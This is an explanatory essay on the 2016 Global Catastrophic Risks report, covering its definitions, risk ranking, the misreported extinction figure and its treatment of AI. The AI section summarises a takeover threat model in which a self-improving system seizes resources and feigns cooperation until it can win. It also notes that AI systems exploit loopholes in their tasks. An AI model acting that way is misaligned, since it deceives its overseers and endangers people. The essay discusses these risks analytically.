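# The Global Catastrophic Risks 2016 report: its method, its treatment of AI and its influence

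## What the report is and who wrote it

*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* is a survey of events that could kill about a tenth of the world's population, such as a nuclear war, a severe pandemic or the impact of a large asteroid. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Stockholm body that funds work on worldwide dangers, published it in April 2016. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2016) wrote it at two small Oxford research groups, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Humanity Institute. They intended it for governments and international bodies. On the day of publication, Farquhar said in HuffPost that the report recommended "routes of action for the world's governments".

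News outlets differed on who produced the report. Labmate Online's *What Are the Biggest Threats to the Future of Humanity?* (2016) credited Oxford University and the Global Priorities Project but not the Foundation. ScienceAlert named the Foundation as publisher and the project as its partner, which agrees with Farquhar's account.

### The authors and their organisations

Four of the five authors (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar, John Halstead and Stefan Schubert) worked at the Global Priorities Project, which Farquhar directed. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* also lists Cotton-Barratt among its own researchers. The fifth author, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, came from the institute. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong's *12 Risks with infinite impact* (2015), a survey for the same Foundation, credits him as the institute's academic project manager.

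The Future of Humanity Institute ran the project jointly with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that encourages people to choose donations and careers by how much good they do. The project's last large publication appears to be *Existential Risk* by Farquhar, Halstead and colleagues (2017), which the same five people wrote with Haydn Belfield and with support from the Finnish foreign ministry.

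The Future of Humanity Institute lasted longer, from 2005 until 16 April 2024. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford University, initially for three years, to work on what its members called big-picture questions for human civilisation. By the end of 2016 it had about 24 people, counting associates and support staff. By the institute's own account, the university's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from raising money or hiring starting in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts.

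The Foundation is the only one of the three bodies that is clearly still at work. Its founder, Laszlo Szombatfalvy (1927–2022), studied law and then art in Budapest, became a professional illusionist, and fled in 1956 to Sweden, where he made a fortune on the stock market. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Laszlo Szombatfalvy, founder and history* records that he gave 500 million Swedish kronor to set up the Foundation in 2012. The idea came from his book *The Greatest Challenges of Our Time*. In it he applied the view of risk that had served him as an investor to the world at large, according to the Foundation's description of itself, which a blogger reproduced in Skeptical Science's *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In that view, the size of a risk is the damage an event would do multiplied by its probability.

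The Foundation still publishes a risk report under the same title. In *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026*, the Foundation's strategic adviser, Jens Orback (2026), introduces five dangers: climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and near-Earth asteroids. Pandemics, which were prominent in the 2016 report, are not among the five.

The 2016 report was the Foundation's second annual survey of global risks and the first to have the title *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The Foundation's website presents it as the first in the Global Catastrophic Risks series, but Pamlin and Armstrong had already surveyed twelve risks, including AI, in February 2015. ScienceAlert treated the 2016 report as an update of the previous year's, and PreventionWeb's *Global catastrophic risks 2017* (2017) describes the next edition as the "third annual report".

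### A tenth of humanity

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "global catastrophic risk" for events or processes that would kill roughly one person in ten worldwide, or do harm of "comparable impact". The world population was about 7.4 billion in 2016, so the threshold was about 740 million deaths. That is far short of extinction, since it would have left about 6.7 billion survivors, roughly the number of people alive in 2007.

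The definition is loose, even though it includes a number. It sets no scale for "comparable impact", so someone has to judge whether a famine that killed 300 million people and broke up a dozen states would count. It also sets no time limit, so the deaths could occur in an afternoon or over two centuries. This matters a good deal for one of the historical cases.

Szombatfalvy's rule shows why events this rare are worth attention. Suppose a catastrophe that would kill 740 million people has a one in 2,000 chance of happening in any given year. Multiplying the two gives an expected toll of 370,000 deaths a year. Seasonal influenza kills about 389,000 people a year, according to an estimate in Our World in Data's *The Spanish flu* (2020). By the rule, the two problems are about the same size, even though influenza puts people in hospital every winter and the catastrophe will probably not happen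 in the lifetime of anyone now living.

Farquhar did not always rest the case on that multiplication. A few months later he co-wrote *Resetting the frame* (Rhodes, Baum and colleagues, 2016), which uses the same 10% threshold. The report sets out the formula, then says that such risks deserve attention because of their potential damage alone, even if the probability seems low. This is a different and weaker claim, because it gives no way to rank two equally damaging catastrophes when one is a thousand times likelier than the other.

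Global catastrophic risk is easily confused with existential risk, a term Bostrom introduced in a 2002 paper for risks that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Gizmodo Australia's coverage of the 2016 report left out the second half of that definition and described existential risks as those severe enough to kill everyone. Under the full definition, the two categories overlap, but neither contains the other. Human extinction belongs to both. A plague that killed one person in ten, after which the world recovered, would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. A worldwide tyranny that killed few people but could never be overthrown would be existential in Bostrom's sense, but it would meet the Oxford definition of a global catastrophe only if it counted as having "comparable impact". The difference matters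 most to people who care about future generations, because a world that cannot recover has lost most of its future.

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, made a related distinction at about the same time. Its "Level 1" events would kill people on a vast scale without directly threatening humanity's survival, while its "Level 2" events would threaten it directly. A disaster that only just met the Oxford threshold would fall in Level 1. The report's single category covers both levels, so a reader has to work out which kind of disaster each passage is about.

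### Which past disasters qualify

Farquhar opened his HuffPost article by writing that the influenza of 1918 killed "as many as one in twenty people", and that the Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian may each have killed nearer to one in six. *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* (2016), *The Atlantic*'s article on the report, makes the firmer claim that those two plagues are the only events of the past two millennia that experts can certify as catastrophes on this scale. The Black Death qualifies, but the case for the Plague of Justinian is much weaker, and every serious estimate puts the 1918 influenza below the threshold.

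The best check on these figures is Joao Fabiano's 2023 review of the evidence, *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe*, which estimates the toll of the Black Death of 1346–1353 region by region. If a third of Europeans died, that was 5.5% of the world's population. The same death rate across the Middle East and North Africa adds 1.5%. There are almost no records for Asia, but if China suffered half as badly as Europe, that adds another 3%, for a total of 10%. Each step is a guess from thin evidence, especially the one for China, so the range of 5% to 15% that Fabiano quotes from an earlier review by Luke Muehlhauser is probably a better summary than any single figure. Some historians now think that two-thirds of Europeans died, which would be 11% of humanity without counting deaths elsewhere. Even so, a global toll of one in six is at the very top of the range the evidence supports.

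The Plague of Justinian reached Constantinople in 542 and recurred until 750, in what historians call the First Plague Pandemic. Fabiano puts the world's population in the year 500 at 253 million, of whom 54 million lived in Europe, North Africa and the Middle East, the regions the plague is known to have reached. A single wave would have had to kill nearly half the people in those regions to kill a tenth of humanity, and almost four in five to kill a sixth. A leading expert's best guess is that about 20% of the inhabitants died in Constantinople, the worst-hit place on record.

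The "one in six" figure probably comes from the choice of denominator. Commonly cited totals run from 30 to 50 million deaths over the whole pandemic, which is 12% to 20% of the 253 million people alive at the start, a range that includes one in six. Fabiano divides the same deaths by the roughly 4.5 billion people born during those two centuries and gets 0.6% to 1%. Even his deliberate worst case, in which the plague stayed at full force throughout the affected regions for the entire period, gives only 4.4%. His method suits the question better, because deaths spread over eight generations should not be measured against the population of one generation. The plague passes the test only if a "process" can last any length of time and its deaths are measured against the population at the start.

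With the 1918 influenza the doubt is about the number of dead. Some 1.8 billion people were alive, so the threshold was 180 million deaths. Our World in Data sets out the published estimates:

| Study | Deaths | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Spreeuwenberg and colleagues (2018) | 17.4 million | just under 1% |
| Patterson and Pyle (1991) | 24.7 to 39.3 million | about 1.4% to 2.1% |
| Johnson and Mueller (2002) | 50 million, perhaps up to 100 million | 2.7%, perhaps up to 5.4% |

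Farquhar's "one in twenty" is the highest figure in the bottom row. It is poorly supported, because Johnson and Mueller added up regional tolls to about 50 million and then said the true toll might be twice as high, and Fabiano points out that they didn't justify the doubling. He also reports the 2018 team's argument that any total above 25 million needs implausible assumptions, such as children dying at the highest rates, which contradicts the data from everywhere outside India. Some claim that the influenza killed 10% of humanity, but that would require almost twice the largest toll any of these studies allows. The influenza could therefore qualify only as having "comparable impact", and if that phrase covers an event that killed between a tenth and a half of the required number, it matters more than the threshold in deciding what qualifies. For comparison, Covid-19 had killed between 0.08%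 and 0.26% of humanity by April 2022.

A much earlier population decline may have been worse. Genetic studies suggest that the breeding population outside Africa shrank by 40% to 90% tens of thousands of years ago, possibly after the Toba supervolcano in Indonesia erupted about 74,000 years ago. The cause and date are disputed, and the decline lasted hundreds of generations.

Farquhar also cited the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, in which President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at "between one in three and even". Researchers in this field have to rely heavily on near misses because only one event in two thousand years clearly qualifies as a global catastrophe, which is too few to calculate a rate from. That event was a plague, so it is no guide to the chance of a nuclear war.

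### The five parts

The report has five parts. In the introduction the authors define their subject and make the case that it deserves attention.

The newspapers wrote about the second part, which covers the individual risks. Nuclear war and natural pandemics are present dangers, while catastrophic climate change, by which Farquhar meant warming of more than about six degrees, is a longer-term one. The authors use "emerging risks" for dangers that are small today but may grow, mostly through new technology: engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence, and geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate). "Exogenous risks" arise independently of human activity, and the examples are supervolcanic eruptions and the impacts of asteroids and comets. This part also has the chart that ranks the risks.

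Part three covers risk factors and interactions between risks. One disaster may make another more likely. On its current website, the Global Challenges Foundation gives the example that rising temperatures and sea levels can force people to migrate, which can contribute to conflict. If such links are strong, a government that assesses each risk separately will underestimate the total risk.

In the fourth part, the authors conclude that institutions collectively spend too little on these risks. The fifth part covers what the world can do and which bodies could do it. The measures include better planning by the World Health Organization for exceptionally bad pandemics and research into food sources that would survive a volcanic winter.

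## How it ranks the risks, and the extinction figure it corrected

### The five-year ranking

In the second part of the report, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sorted nine risks on a chart with two scales. One is the likelihood that each risk would cause a global catastrophe in the five years from 2016. The other is importance, which journalists interpreted in different ways. ScienceAlert wrote of high-risk and low-risk threats, while Skeptical Science took the scale to measure impact. Davis (2016), in *These Are The Biggest Threats To The Future Of Humanity*, wrote that the lowest-placed risks were the ones that had not received attention, which would mean the bottom of the chart showed neglected risks rather than small ones.

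The accounts agree better on where each risk falls:

| Place in the ranking | Risks |
|---|---|
| Likelier within five years | Natural pandemic, engineered pandemic, nuclear war |
| Less likely within five years | Catastrophic climate change, catastrophic disruption from AI, failure of geoengineering |
| Lowest | Asteroid impact, supervolcanic eruption, unknown risks |

Natural pandemic had the top right-hand corner to itself, according to Skeptical Science.

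The ranking is a matter of judgement because the kind of evidence differs from risk to risk. For pandemics, there is a record of past events. Big Think's *What's Going to Kill You?* (2016) quotes the report's main figure, taken from the British government's National Risk Register, of a 1 in 20 to 1 in 2 chance that a pandemic would kill up to 1% of the UK population within five years. The report also counts ten influenza pandemics in 300 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one in any five years is about 15%, which is within the register's range.

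But none of those ten pandemics killed more than 5% of the world's population, and the report's definition requires 10%. Ranking natural pandemics first therefore also depends on a judgement about how much worse a new disease could be than any on record. The authors gave the example, reported by the International Business Times, of a disease that spreads as easily as influenza and kills as often as Ebola. They thought the H5N1 bird flu virus might become such a disease.

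The evidence on the risk of nuclear war comes from near misses and models. *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* repeats the report's account of a 1995 incident in which Russian systems mistook a Norwegian weather rocket for a possible attack and President Yeltsin had the nuclear suitcase open in front of him. In one model the authors cite, 4,000 nuclear weapons put 150 million tonnes of smoke into the atmosphere and cool the planet by 8°C. By the report's figures, the United States had 4,760 warheads and Russia 4,300, so either country alone had enough for that scenario.

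Farquhar told *The Atlantic* that the risk of six to ten degrees of warming was above 3% even if the world cut emissions fast, and about 10% on a more plausible path. That much warming takes many decades, so almost none of this risk falls within five years. Gizmodo Australia agreed that a climate catastrophe was unlikely in that time, and thought the report had probably overstated the five-year risk from AI.

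Asteroids and supervolcanoes have the firmest numbers. Gizmodo Australia put the odds of an asteroid strike at 1 in 1,250 per century and the interval between supervolcanic eruptions at 30,000 to 50,000 years. It concluded that both were almost too unlikely to consider. Over five years, that is about 1 in 25,000 for an asteroid and between 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 10,000 for a supervolcano. The chance of a global catastrophe from either is lower, because some of these events would kill far fewer than a tenth of humanity.

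The report puts "unknown risks" in the bottom group, although the authors wrote, in a passage that ScienceAlert quotes, that "many of the most important future risks may be at present unknown". Their example was nuclear weapons, which few people could have predicted forty years before their discovery. The two positions are compatible if new dangers take decades to develop. A danger that nobody had thought of by 2016 was unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity by 2021, though it might well do so by 2100.

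The short horizon makes the chart more useful for emergency planning than for deciding what to research. A steady risk, such as an asteroid impact, is about twenty times greater over a century than over five years. A risk that grows with technology or accumulated emissions may be negligible over five years but among the largest over a century. Which danger is biggest therefore depends on the period, which the coverage often didn't specify. *The Atlantic* reported that the authors held climate change and nuclear war "far above the rest". Big Think called climate change the single biggest threat, in an article with a headline about the most likely causes of death "This Year". Skeptical Science, citing the same chart, said the biggest threat was natural pandemics.

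### "In the next five years"

Several outlets reported the ranking as a forecast. A *Daily Mail* headline, reproduced by Skeptical Science, said that killer robots, asteroids or pandemics "could wipe out humanity in the next five years". The International Business Times described the risks as those most likely to cause human extinction, although the report's threshold was the death of a tenth of the population.

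Farquhar told *The Atlantic* that the authors did not expect any of the events they described to happen in any ten-year period: "They might—but, on balance, they probably won't". He compared preparing for them to fitting airbags and wearing seat belts, which people do even though a crash on any one journey is unlikely. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, printed the remark alongside the three top-ranked risks.

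The remark and the ranking are consistent. "Higher likelihood", the phrase Davis quotes from the report, compares risks with each other, and the most likely of nine improbable events may still be improbable. Farquhar's remark is also weaker than it may sound, since even an event with a 30% chance of happening in a decade "probably won't" happen, and neither the headlines nor the denial gave readers a usable probability.

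### Covid-19 as a test

The five years ended in April 2021, in the second year of the Covid-19 pandemic. The World Health Organization later estimated that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died in normal conditions, about 0.19% of a world population of 7.8 billion. The report's main criterion for a global catastrophe, the death of a tenth of the population, would have required 780 million deaths, about 52 times as many, so Covid-19 did not meet it. The pandemic could qualify only under the "comparable impact" clause, and only if lockdowns, lost schooling and economic damage were together as harmful as another 760 million deaths or more.

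Covid-19 supports the figure from the National Risk Register, because it was a pandemic that killed less than 1% of the British population. It is much weaker evidence for the ranking. None of the named catastrophes on the chart occurred between 2016 and 2021, but that was the most likely outcome whether pandemics were a hundred times more likely than asteroids or a hundred times less likely. Testing the order of such rare events would take many centuries of observation, though the ranking can still be criticised for its reasoning.

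### Links between the risks

The chart shows each risk separately, so it can't show the links between risks that the report's third part covers. For example, climate change may cause conflict by forcing people to migrate. Geoengineering depends on climate change even more directly, since a government would have little reason to attempt it if the planet weren't warming. Cutting emissions would therefore reduce at least two of the nine risks, and perhaps also the risk of war.

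Farquhar told *The Atlantic* there was some evidence that the First World War and the 1918 influenza were a single catastrophic event. Even together, they killed only about 6% of humanity.

Different disasters can also cause harm in the same way. Smoke from a nuclear war and ash from a supervolcano would both block sunlight and ruin harvests. A food source that needs little sunlight would help in either case, so assessing nuclear war alone would understate that food source's value.

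Such links can make a double disaster much more likely. Suppose a severe pandemic and a nuclear war each have a 1% chance of happening in a given decade. If they are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. If a pandemic would strain relations between states enough to raise the chance of war to 10%, the chance of both is 1 in 1,000. The war would then strike a world that the pandemic had already weakened, and this combination may be a more likely route to extinction than any single event on the chart.

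Some risks are linked through politics. The Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020 Annual Report* (2020) warned that Covid-19 could cause a dramatic fall in public and political attention to climate change. It also reported the hope that governments would use their recovery spending to build greener economies. One disaster can thus make another more or less likely, and it may be hard to predict which.

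### The car-crash comparison

The report's best-known claim was that the average person is over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. This claim relied on a number from the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change that the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government.

Stern had to decide how much weight to give the welfare of people not yet born. Economists commonly discount future welfare simply because it lies in the future. Stern thought this unethical, and discounted it only because humanity might not survive. He assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year from causes other than climate change, so welfare a year from now counts for 99.9% of welfare today, and welfare a century from now for about 90%. The discount also lets the model compare policies, which it could not do if an endless future had infinite weight.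 At 0.1% a year, the weights of all future years add up to 1,000, so the whole future counts for as much as a thousand years at today's level of welfare.

This procedure does not require 0.1% to be an accurate estimate of the danger. In *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)* (2007), Stern and his co-authors called economic modelling over centuries "grossly simplistic" and said that the Review's modelling only supplemented its wider account of the risks.

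The fullest account of what happened next is *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, by the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman (2016). In the body of the report, the authors wrote that the Stern Review "suggested a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year". Sandman calls "suggested" technically accurate but surely misleading, because the figure was purely hypothetical. Elsewhere in the report, the authors acknowledged that nobody can estimate the yearly risk of extinction robustly. But they also gave a full page to a two-sentence pull-quote that called the Stern Review's assumption an estimate. Its first sentence repeated the 0.1%, and its second began "If this estimate is correct" and went on to the car-crash comparison.

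Farquhar was more careful in HuffPost. He said the comparison held if the Stern Review was "right to use" a 0.1% risk, wording that is closer to what Stern had done.

*The Atlantic* published Robinson Meyer's article on 29 April 2016. Its subtitle was the second half of the pull-quote's second sentence, without the "if". The original text, which a blog preserved, introduced the 0.1% figure as a risk from climate change or accidental nuclear war and said the Stern Review had "estimated" it. It also credited the 9.5% risk over a century to the Global Challenges Foundation.

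Other outlets moved further from the source. Slashdot's *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely* attributed the yearly 0.1% to the Foundation as well. In *Don't Worry About Car Crashes*, published on 4 May, Geier (2016) told *Fortune* readers, without stating any condition, that they were more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car accident.

By then, a critic on Tumblr had already pointed out that Stern never offered 0.1% as an empirical estimate. The critic was probably the mathematician whom Cook (2016) quotes in *The end is nigh!* as finding the Future of Humanity Institute "very confused re: the future of humanity". The Global Priorities Project responded with an errata post that accepted the basic criticism and linked to it. According to Sandman, the critic and the authors agreed on how the distortion had come about, but not on how far it was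 deliberate.

The authors also asked *The Atlantic* for a correction. The magazine changed its text and added a note saying the earlier version had presented "an economic modeling assumption" as "a vetted scholarly estimate". The note gave the assumption as a ".01 chance" of extinction per year, which is 1%, or ten times the figure it was correcting.

### Sandman's verdict

Sandman thought the authors had done as much to correct the mistake as anyone could reasonably expect, and that it was a familiar kind of mistake. In 2004 an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control used a computer model to estimate deaths from an influenza pandemic under a set of assumptions. The result was 2 to 7.4 million deaths, which many news organisations reported as the agency's prediction.

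He also thought the report's main point survived. People take precautions against car crashes although they know a crash is unlikely, so they could reasonably take precautions against unlikely catastrophes too. This is right but incomplete, because the chance of catastrophe must also be large enough to justify the cost, and the 0.1% figure was meant to show that it was. Without that figure, Sandman relies on a widespread sense that the probability is "not trivial". That is enough to justify studying the risks and taking cheap precautions, but too vague to help a government decide whether to spend a million pounds or a billion.

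Sandman doubted that a sound number would have persuaded many people anyway. He thought the public tends to exaggerate the risk of unlikely disasters but treats the most extreme ones as impossible.

### The arithmetic

If the chance of extinction is 0.1% every year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.999 to the power of 100, or 90.5%. The chance of extinction within the century is therefore 9.5%, as *The Atlantic* reported.

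The "five times" figure is harder to reproduce. *The Atlantic* compared the 0.1% with an American's chance of dying in a car crash, 1 in 9,395 a year or 1 in 120 over a lifetime. (Geier converted 1 in 120 to 1.2%, but it is 0.8%.) Those figures make extinction about nine times as likely as a fatal crash, both in a single year and over a lifetime.

The authors probably used worldwide road deaths. The pull-quote referred to "a typical person", which *The Atlantic* changed to "the average American". The World Health Organization put road deaths at about 1.25 million a year at the time, or roughly one person in 5,800. A yearly risk of 0.1% is 5.8 times that, which fits "more than five times". The worldwide total includes pedestrians and motorcyclists, so the term "car crash" was imprecise.

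The assumption gives stranger results over longer periods. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on the work of the philosopher David Thorstad, calculates that a constant risk of 0.1% a year means a 99.3% chance of extinction within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years, about as long as agriculture has existed.

Most of that pessimism comes from treating the rate as certain never to change. If there is instead a one-in-ten chance that humanity, having survived the next century, reduces the risk to almost nothing, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 9%, some 2,000 times higher than under the fixed rate. A fixed annual rate of 0.1% may be a tolerable way to discount the next century or two, but it is a poor basis for forecasting survival over 10,000 years.

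Snyder-Beattie, one of the report's five authors, later helped produce a much better supported figure. With Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall he published *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), which uses the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of ending the species each year, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million. They concluded that the natural rate is almost certainly lower than 1 in 14,000. They also examined the bias that arises because nobody could have made the calculation if humanity had died out, and found it unlikely to change the result.

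Stern's 0.1% is 14 times higher than their limit. It could be correct only if nearly all of the danger came from human activity, which the limit does not cover. The 200,000 years include only a few decades with nuclear weapons and fewer with genetic engineering, and *Extinction of the human species*, a later review, predicts that new technology will make even more devastating weapons possible. Humanity survived 74 years with nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2019. If these weapons had carried a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, the chance of surviving that long would have been 93%. At 1% a year it would still have been 48%, so the record cannot rule out a risk ten times as high as the one Stern assumed.

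## What the report says about artificial intelligence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class artificial intelligence as an emerging risk. In a passage quoted by the International Business Times, they explain that catastrophic risks from emerging technology are "less well understood", and that a handful of technologies could endanger civilisation and the biosphere while also promising large benefits. They first name biotechnology, which could produce pathogens far more harmful than any in nature. They then write, without giving a date or probability, that "in the longer run, artificial intelligence could cause massive disruption".

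Global Catastrophic Risks 2016 treats the risks from asteroids and supervolcanoes as better understood than those from AI. The processes behind impacts and eruptions have not changed for a very long time, so their past rate can be used to estimate their future rate. AI had no such record, because nobody had yet built a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.

"Massive disruption" could mean anything from mass unemployment to human extinction. Gizmodo Australia gives the chart's label as "catastrophic disruption from artificial intelligence", which is narrower. Unemployment would meet the report's threshold only if it did as much harm as about 740 million deaths, for instance by leading to famine or war.

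### Farquhar's remarks to the press

The best-known explanation of how AI might do such harm probably comes from an interview rather than the report. Davis wrote that "the team" had warned that AI might out-compete humans, especially "if its goals don't match with what humanity's values are". The wording sounds spoken, and the same article quotes Farquhar talking to the Press Association, a British news agency. If the remark was Farquhar's, he went further than the report's sentence on disruption by naming a specific and disputed mechanism. Davis added that critics had blamed talk of robot uprisings for slow progress in the field.

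In a general statement printed by the International Business Times, Farquhar also said that he did not expect the risks "to materialise tomorrow, or even this year", and that new technologies could reduce such risks as well as increase them. The timing is consistent with the phrase "in the longer run". Labmate Online left out that qualification and listed AI among the threats that humanity was "likely to face over the next few years".

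### How mismatched goals could cause a catastrophe

Two earlier documents from the same circle of researchers explain the mechanism in more detail. The first is the Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief written with the Global Priorities Project, with Cotton-Barratt among its seven authors. The second is the 2015 survey by Pamlin and Armstrong, in which Armstrong wrote the chapter on the individual risks.

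Both cover several other dangers, but their sections on AI are mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could think and plan across all the fields in which humans can, unlike a program that only plays chess. Armstrong's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers build a system about as capable as a person. Because it is software, they can copy it at will, train the copies for different professions and run them on ever faster computers.
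2. If the system becomes good at computer research, it can improve its own design. Each improvement makes the next one easier, and its abilities grow very quickly, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion.
3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more intelligence and more resources, so the system would probably acquire both. A machine built to prove theorems, for example, would prove more of them with more computers and more electricity.
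4. Unless its goals specify the survival and value of humanity in exhaustive detail, it would reshape the world without leaving room for people.

No step in the argument requires the AI to be hostile. Armstrong thought AI was more likely to cause extinction than any lesser harm, which made it unique among the twelve risks. He reasoned that a system that predicted it would lose would keep cooperating, and that one able to bring down civilisation could also kill the survivors.

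The second step is the least certain. Armstrong accepted that extra intelligence might bring diminishing returns, leaving many AIs of differing ability and none dominant. The dangers would then be economic disruption, AI-enabled warfare and any weapons AI helped people invent. The conclusion about extinction also depends on the AI's foresight because, according to the chapter's notes, people might contain an attack by an AI that had to attack before it was ready. Extinction is therefore the most likely harm only if the AI is far more capable than its opponents and judges its chances well.

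In the 2014 brief, the Future of Humanity Institute described two other routes to disaster, neither of which requires a machine that seeks power for itself. In one, the system does what its owners want, and the country or group that controls the first advanced AGI could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in hacking, weapons research or economic output. The other is an accident in which a system takes a destructive action as an unforeseen way of completing its task.

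Competition could make any of these outcomes more likely. Armstrong summarised *Racing to the precipice*, a 2013 paper that models several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team can gain speed by taking fewer precautions, and without an enforceable agreement each takes more risk than it would like. The race is safer when there are fewer teams, when they are less hostile to each other, and when skipping precautions gains them less speed. It is also safer when the teams do not know how far the others have got, probably in part because a team that knows it is slightly behind may take less care in order to get ahead.

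"Massive disruption" could describe the result of any of these routes. This made the 2016 sentence easier to defend than Armstrong's argument. It also made it less useful, because a government would prepare differently for a rival's AI monopoly than for a fault in its own system.

### Why AI could be important but unlikely within five years

The 2014 brief relied on expert opinion for its AGI timescale. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, leading AI researchers saw a 10% chance that AGI able to do most human jobs would exist within two decades, and a 50% chance by 2050. They thought a very good outcome was the most likely, but put the chance of an "extremely bad" one at 7%. The brief dates the survey of timescales to 2012, but its footnote cites a 2011 report.

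Armstrong gave such forecasts little weight, writing that expert opinion on when AI would arrive had proved very unreliable and could be too early or too late. The 2015 survey's chart gives AI a 0–10% chance of an "infinite impact" within 100 years, meaning either the end of human life or a collapse of civilisation into great suffering without recovery. No other risk on the chart has more than a 0.1% chance of that outcome. But because the range for AI starts at zero, it is consistent with AI posing no such risk or being by far the worst danger in the survey. Pamlin and Armstrong described their probabilities as placeholders.

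Rough numbers show how a risk can be both important and remote. On the brief's figures, the chance that AGI arrives by 2050 and turns out extremely badly is 50% of 7%, or 3.5%, and such an outcome could kill many times more people than the report's threshold requires. For the five years from 2016, the chance is much smaller. Spreading the 10% evenly over two decades gives a 2.5% chance of AGI in any five years, and 7% of that is less than 0.2%. The figure for the first five years would be lower still, because the experts presumably thought AGI more likely towards the end of the two decades than at the start. The calculation assumes that AGI is no more dangerous if it comes early.

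Governments may need to act on a risk even when its five-year probability is low. The brief points out that only six years separated Einstein's warning letter to President Roosevelt from the bombing of Hiroshima. A five-year ranking drawn up in August 1939 could correctly have rated nuclear attack unlikely, but a government that ignored the subject for that reason would have had only one year left when the period ended. The Future of Humanity Institute concluded that a political response might come too late if it began only when a technology was close.

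Gizmodo Australia agreed that people should be concerned about AI but objected that the report had probably overstated the risk within five years. The chart's separate scales for likelihood and importance answer most of this objection. AI was in the less likely group, and Gizmodo Australia itself listed it among the low-probability events. AI's place above asteroids and supervolcanoes could reflect its importance without implying that disaster was near.

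The reply is weaker if the chart also meant that AI was more likely than an asteroid strike to cause a catastrophe by 2021. Gizmodo's odds imply a five-year chance of a strike of about 1 in 25,000. The brief's figures give an upper limit for AI of about 1 in 570. AI would be the less likely of the two only if its real chance were more than 40 times lower than that limit, which is plausible if hardly any experts expected AGI by 2021.

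### From future machines to military command

The Global Challenges Foundation gave AI more space in its later surveys. The *Global Challenges Annual Report 2018* covers it in two pages near the end of the list of risks, between solar geoengineering and unknown risks. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* gives it seven pages. The 2022 edition gives it eight and places it third, after weapons of mass destruction and pandemics. Page counts are a crude measure, but they suggest that the Foundation no longer treated AI as a speculative addition.

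The Global Challenges Foundation's website still lists AI on its *Emerging and unknown risks* page, alongside nanotechnology, quantum computing and black holes. The concerns given there are the role of machines in decision-making and the "potential displacement of human control". These are closer to Farquhar's remark than to the sentence in the 2016 report.

The AI chapter in the latest edition, the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026), is narrower and covers military decision-making. Denise Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University, wrote the main article. Several countries already use AI systems that analyse intelligence data and recommend actions to commanders, and the chapter's introduction describes this as "no longer a distant or hypothetical future".

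A military AI system can be dangerous without having goals of its own. A system trained on one kind of conflict may give bad advice in another, and an enemy may feed it false data. Its speed leaves commanders less time to notice errors, and they may trust it too readily. If both sides use such systems, one false reading can set off a series of responses that neither government intended. Garcia considers nuclear command the gravest case. A fault in an early-warning system could look like an attack, and leaders might feel forced to respond before they understood what was happening.

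The 2016 chart would class such a disaster as nuclear war rather than AI. It put nuclear war in the more likely group, so AI adds to one of the report's most pressing risks in this way even if "catastrophic disruption from AI" remains unlikely.

| Work | Main danger from AI | Timescale | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute (2014) | One group gains decisive power, or an advanced system causes an accident | AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 | 7% for an "extremely bad" outcome |
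| Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) | A system with the wrong goals causes extinction | Arrival date very uncertain | 0–10% within 100 years |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2016) | "Massive disruption" | "In the longer run" | In the less likely group for the five years from 2016 |
| Global Challenges Foundation (2026) | Military systems contribute to unintended escalation | Already in use | No figure |

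The 2026 chapter presents the danger with more certainty than the earlier works do, because armies are using the systems, but it is no more precise about the chance of a catastrophe. It leaves out the main subject of Armstrong's chapter, a machine too capable for anyone to control. This omission makes its case easier to accept for readers who doubt that such a machine is possible, but a government that relied on the 2026 edition alone would be unprepared for such a machine.

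Garcia and *Racing to the precipice* also disagree about secrecy. Garcia argues that states hide their military AI, which leads rivals to assume the worst and speeds up the race. Garcia therefore recommends more transparency. In *Racing to the precipice*, knowing more about rivals makes the outcome more dangerous. The two views may apply to different kinds of information. Telling a rival which safeguards a system has could calm a race, but revealing the exact size of one's lead could give the rival a reason to drop its own safeguards.

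### The 2016 framing in late 2026

Global Catastrophic Risks 2016 classed AI as an emerging risk, a decision that has held up well. A danger that the report placed "in the longer run" became part of military operations within ten years. The phrase was not wrong, but it gave governments no idea how soon they would need to act.

AI has so far caused no harm near the report's threshold for a global catastrophe, so the expectation of "catastrophic disruption" is still untested.

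There is more evidence on the question of goals. AI systems often exploit loopholes in their tasks, which resembles the accident that the Future of Humanity Institute described in 2014. The institute's brief noted that even the primitive systems of the time behaved unpredictably to complete their tasks. Such faults can therefore occur in systems much weaker than the ones the institute was most concerned about, and on a scale small enough for developers to learn from them.

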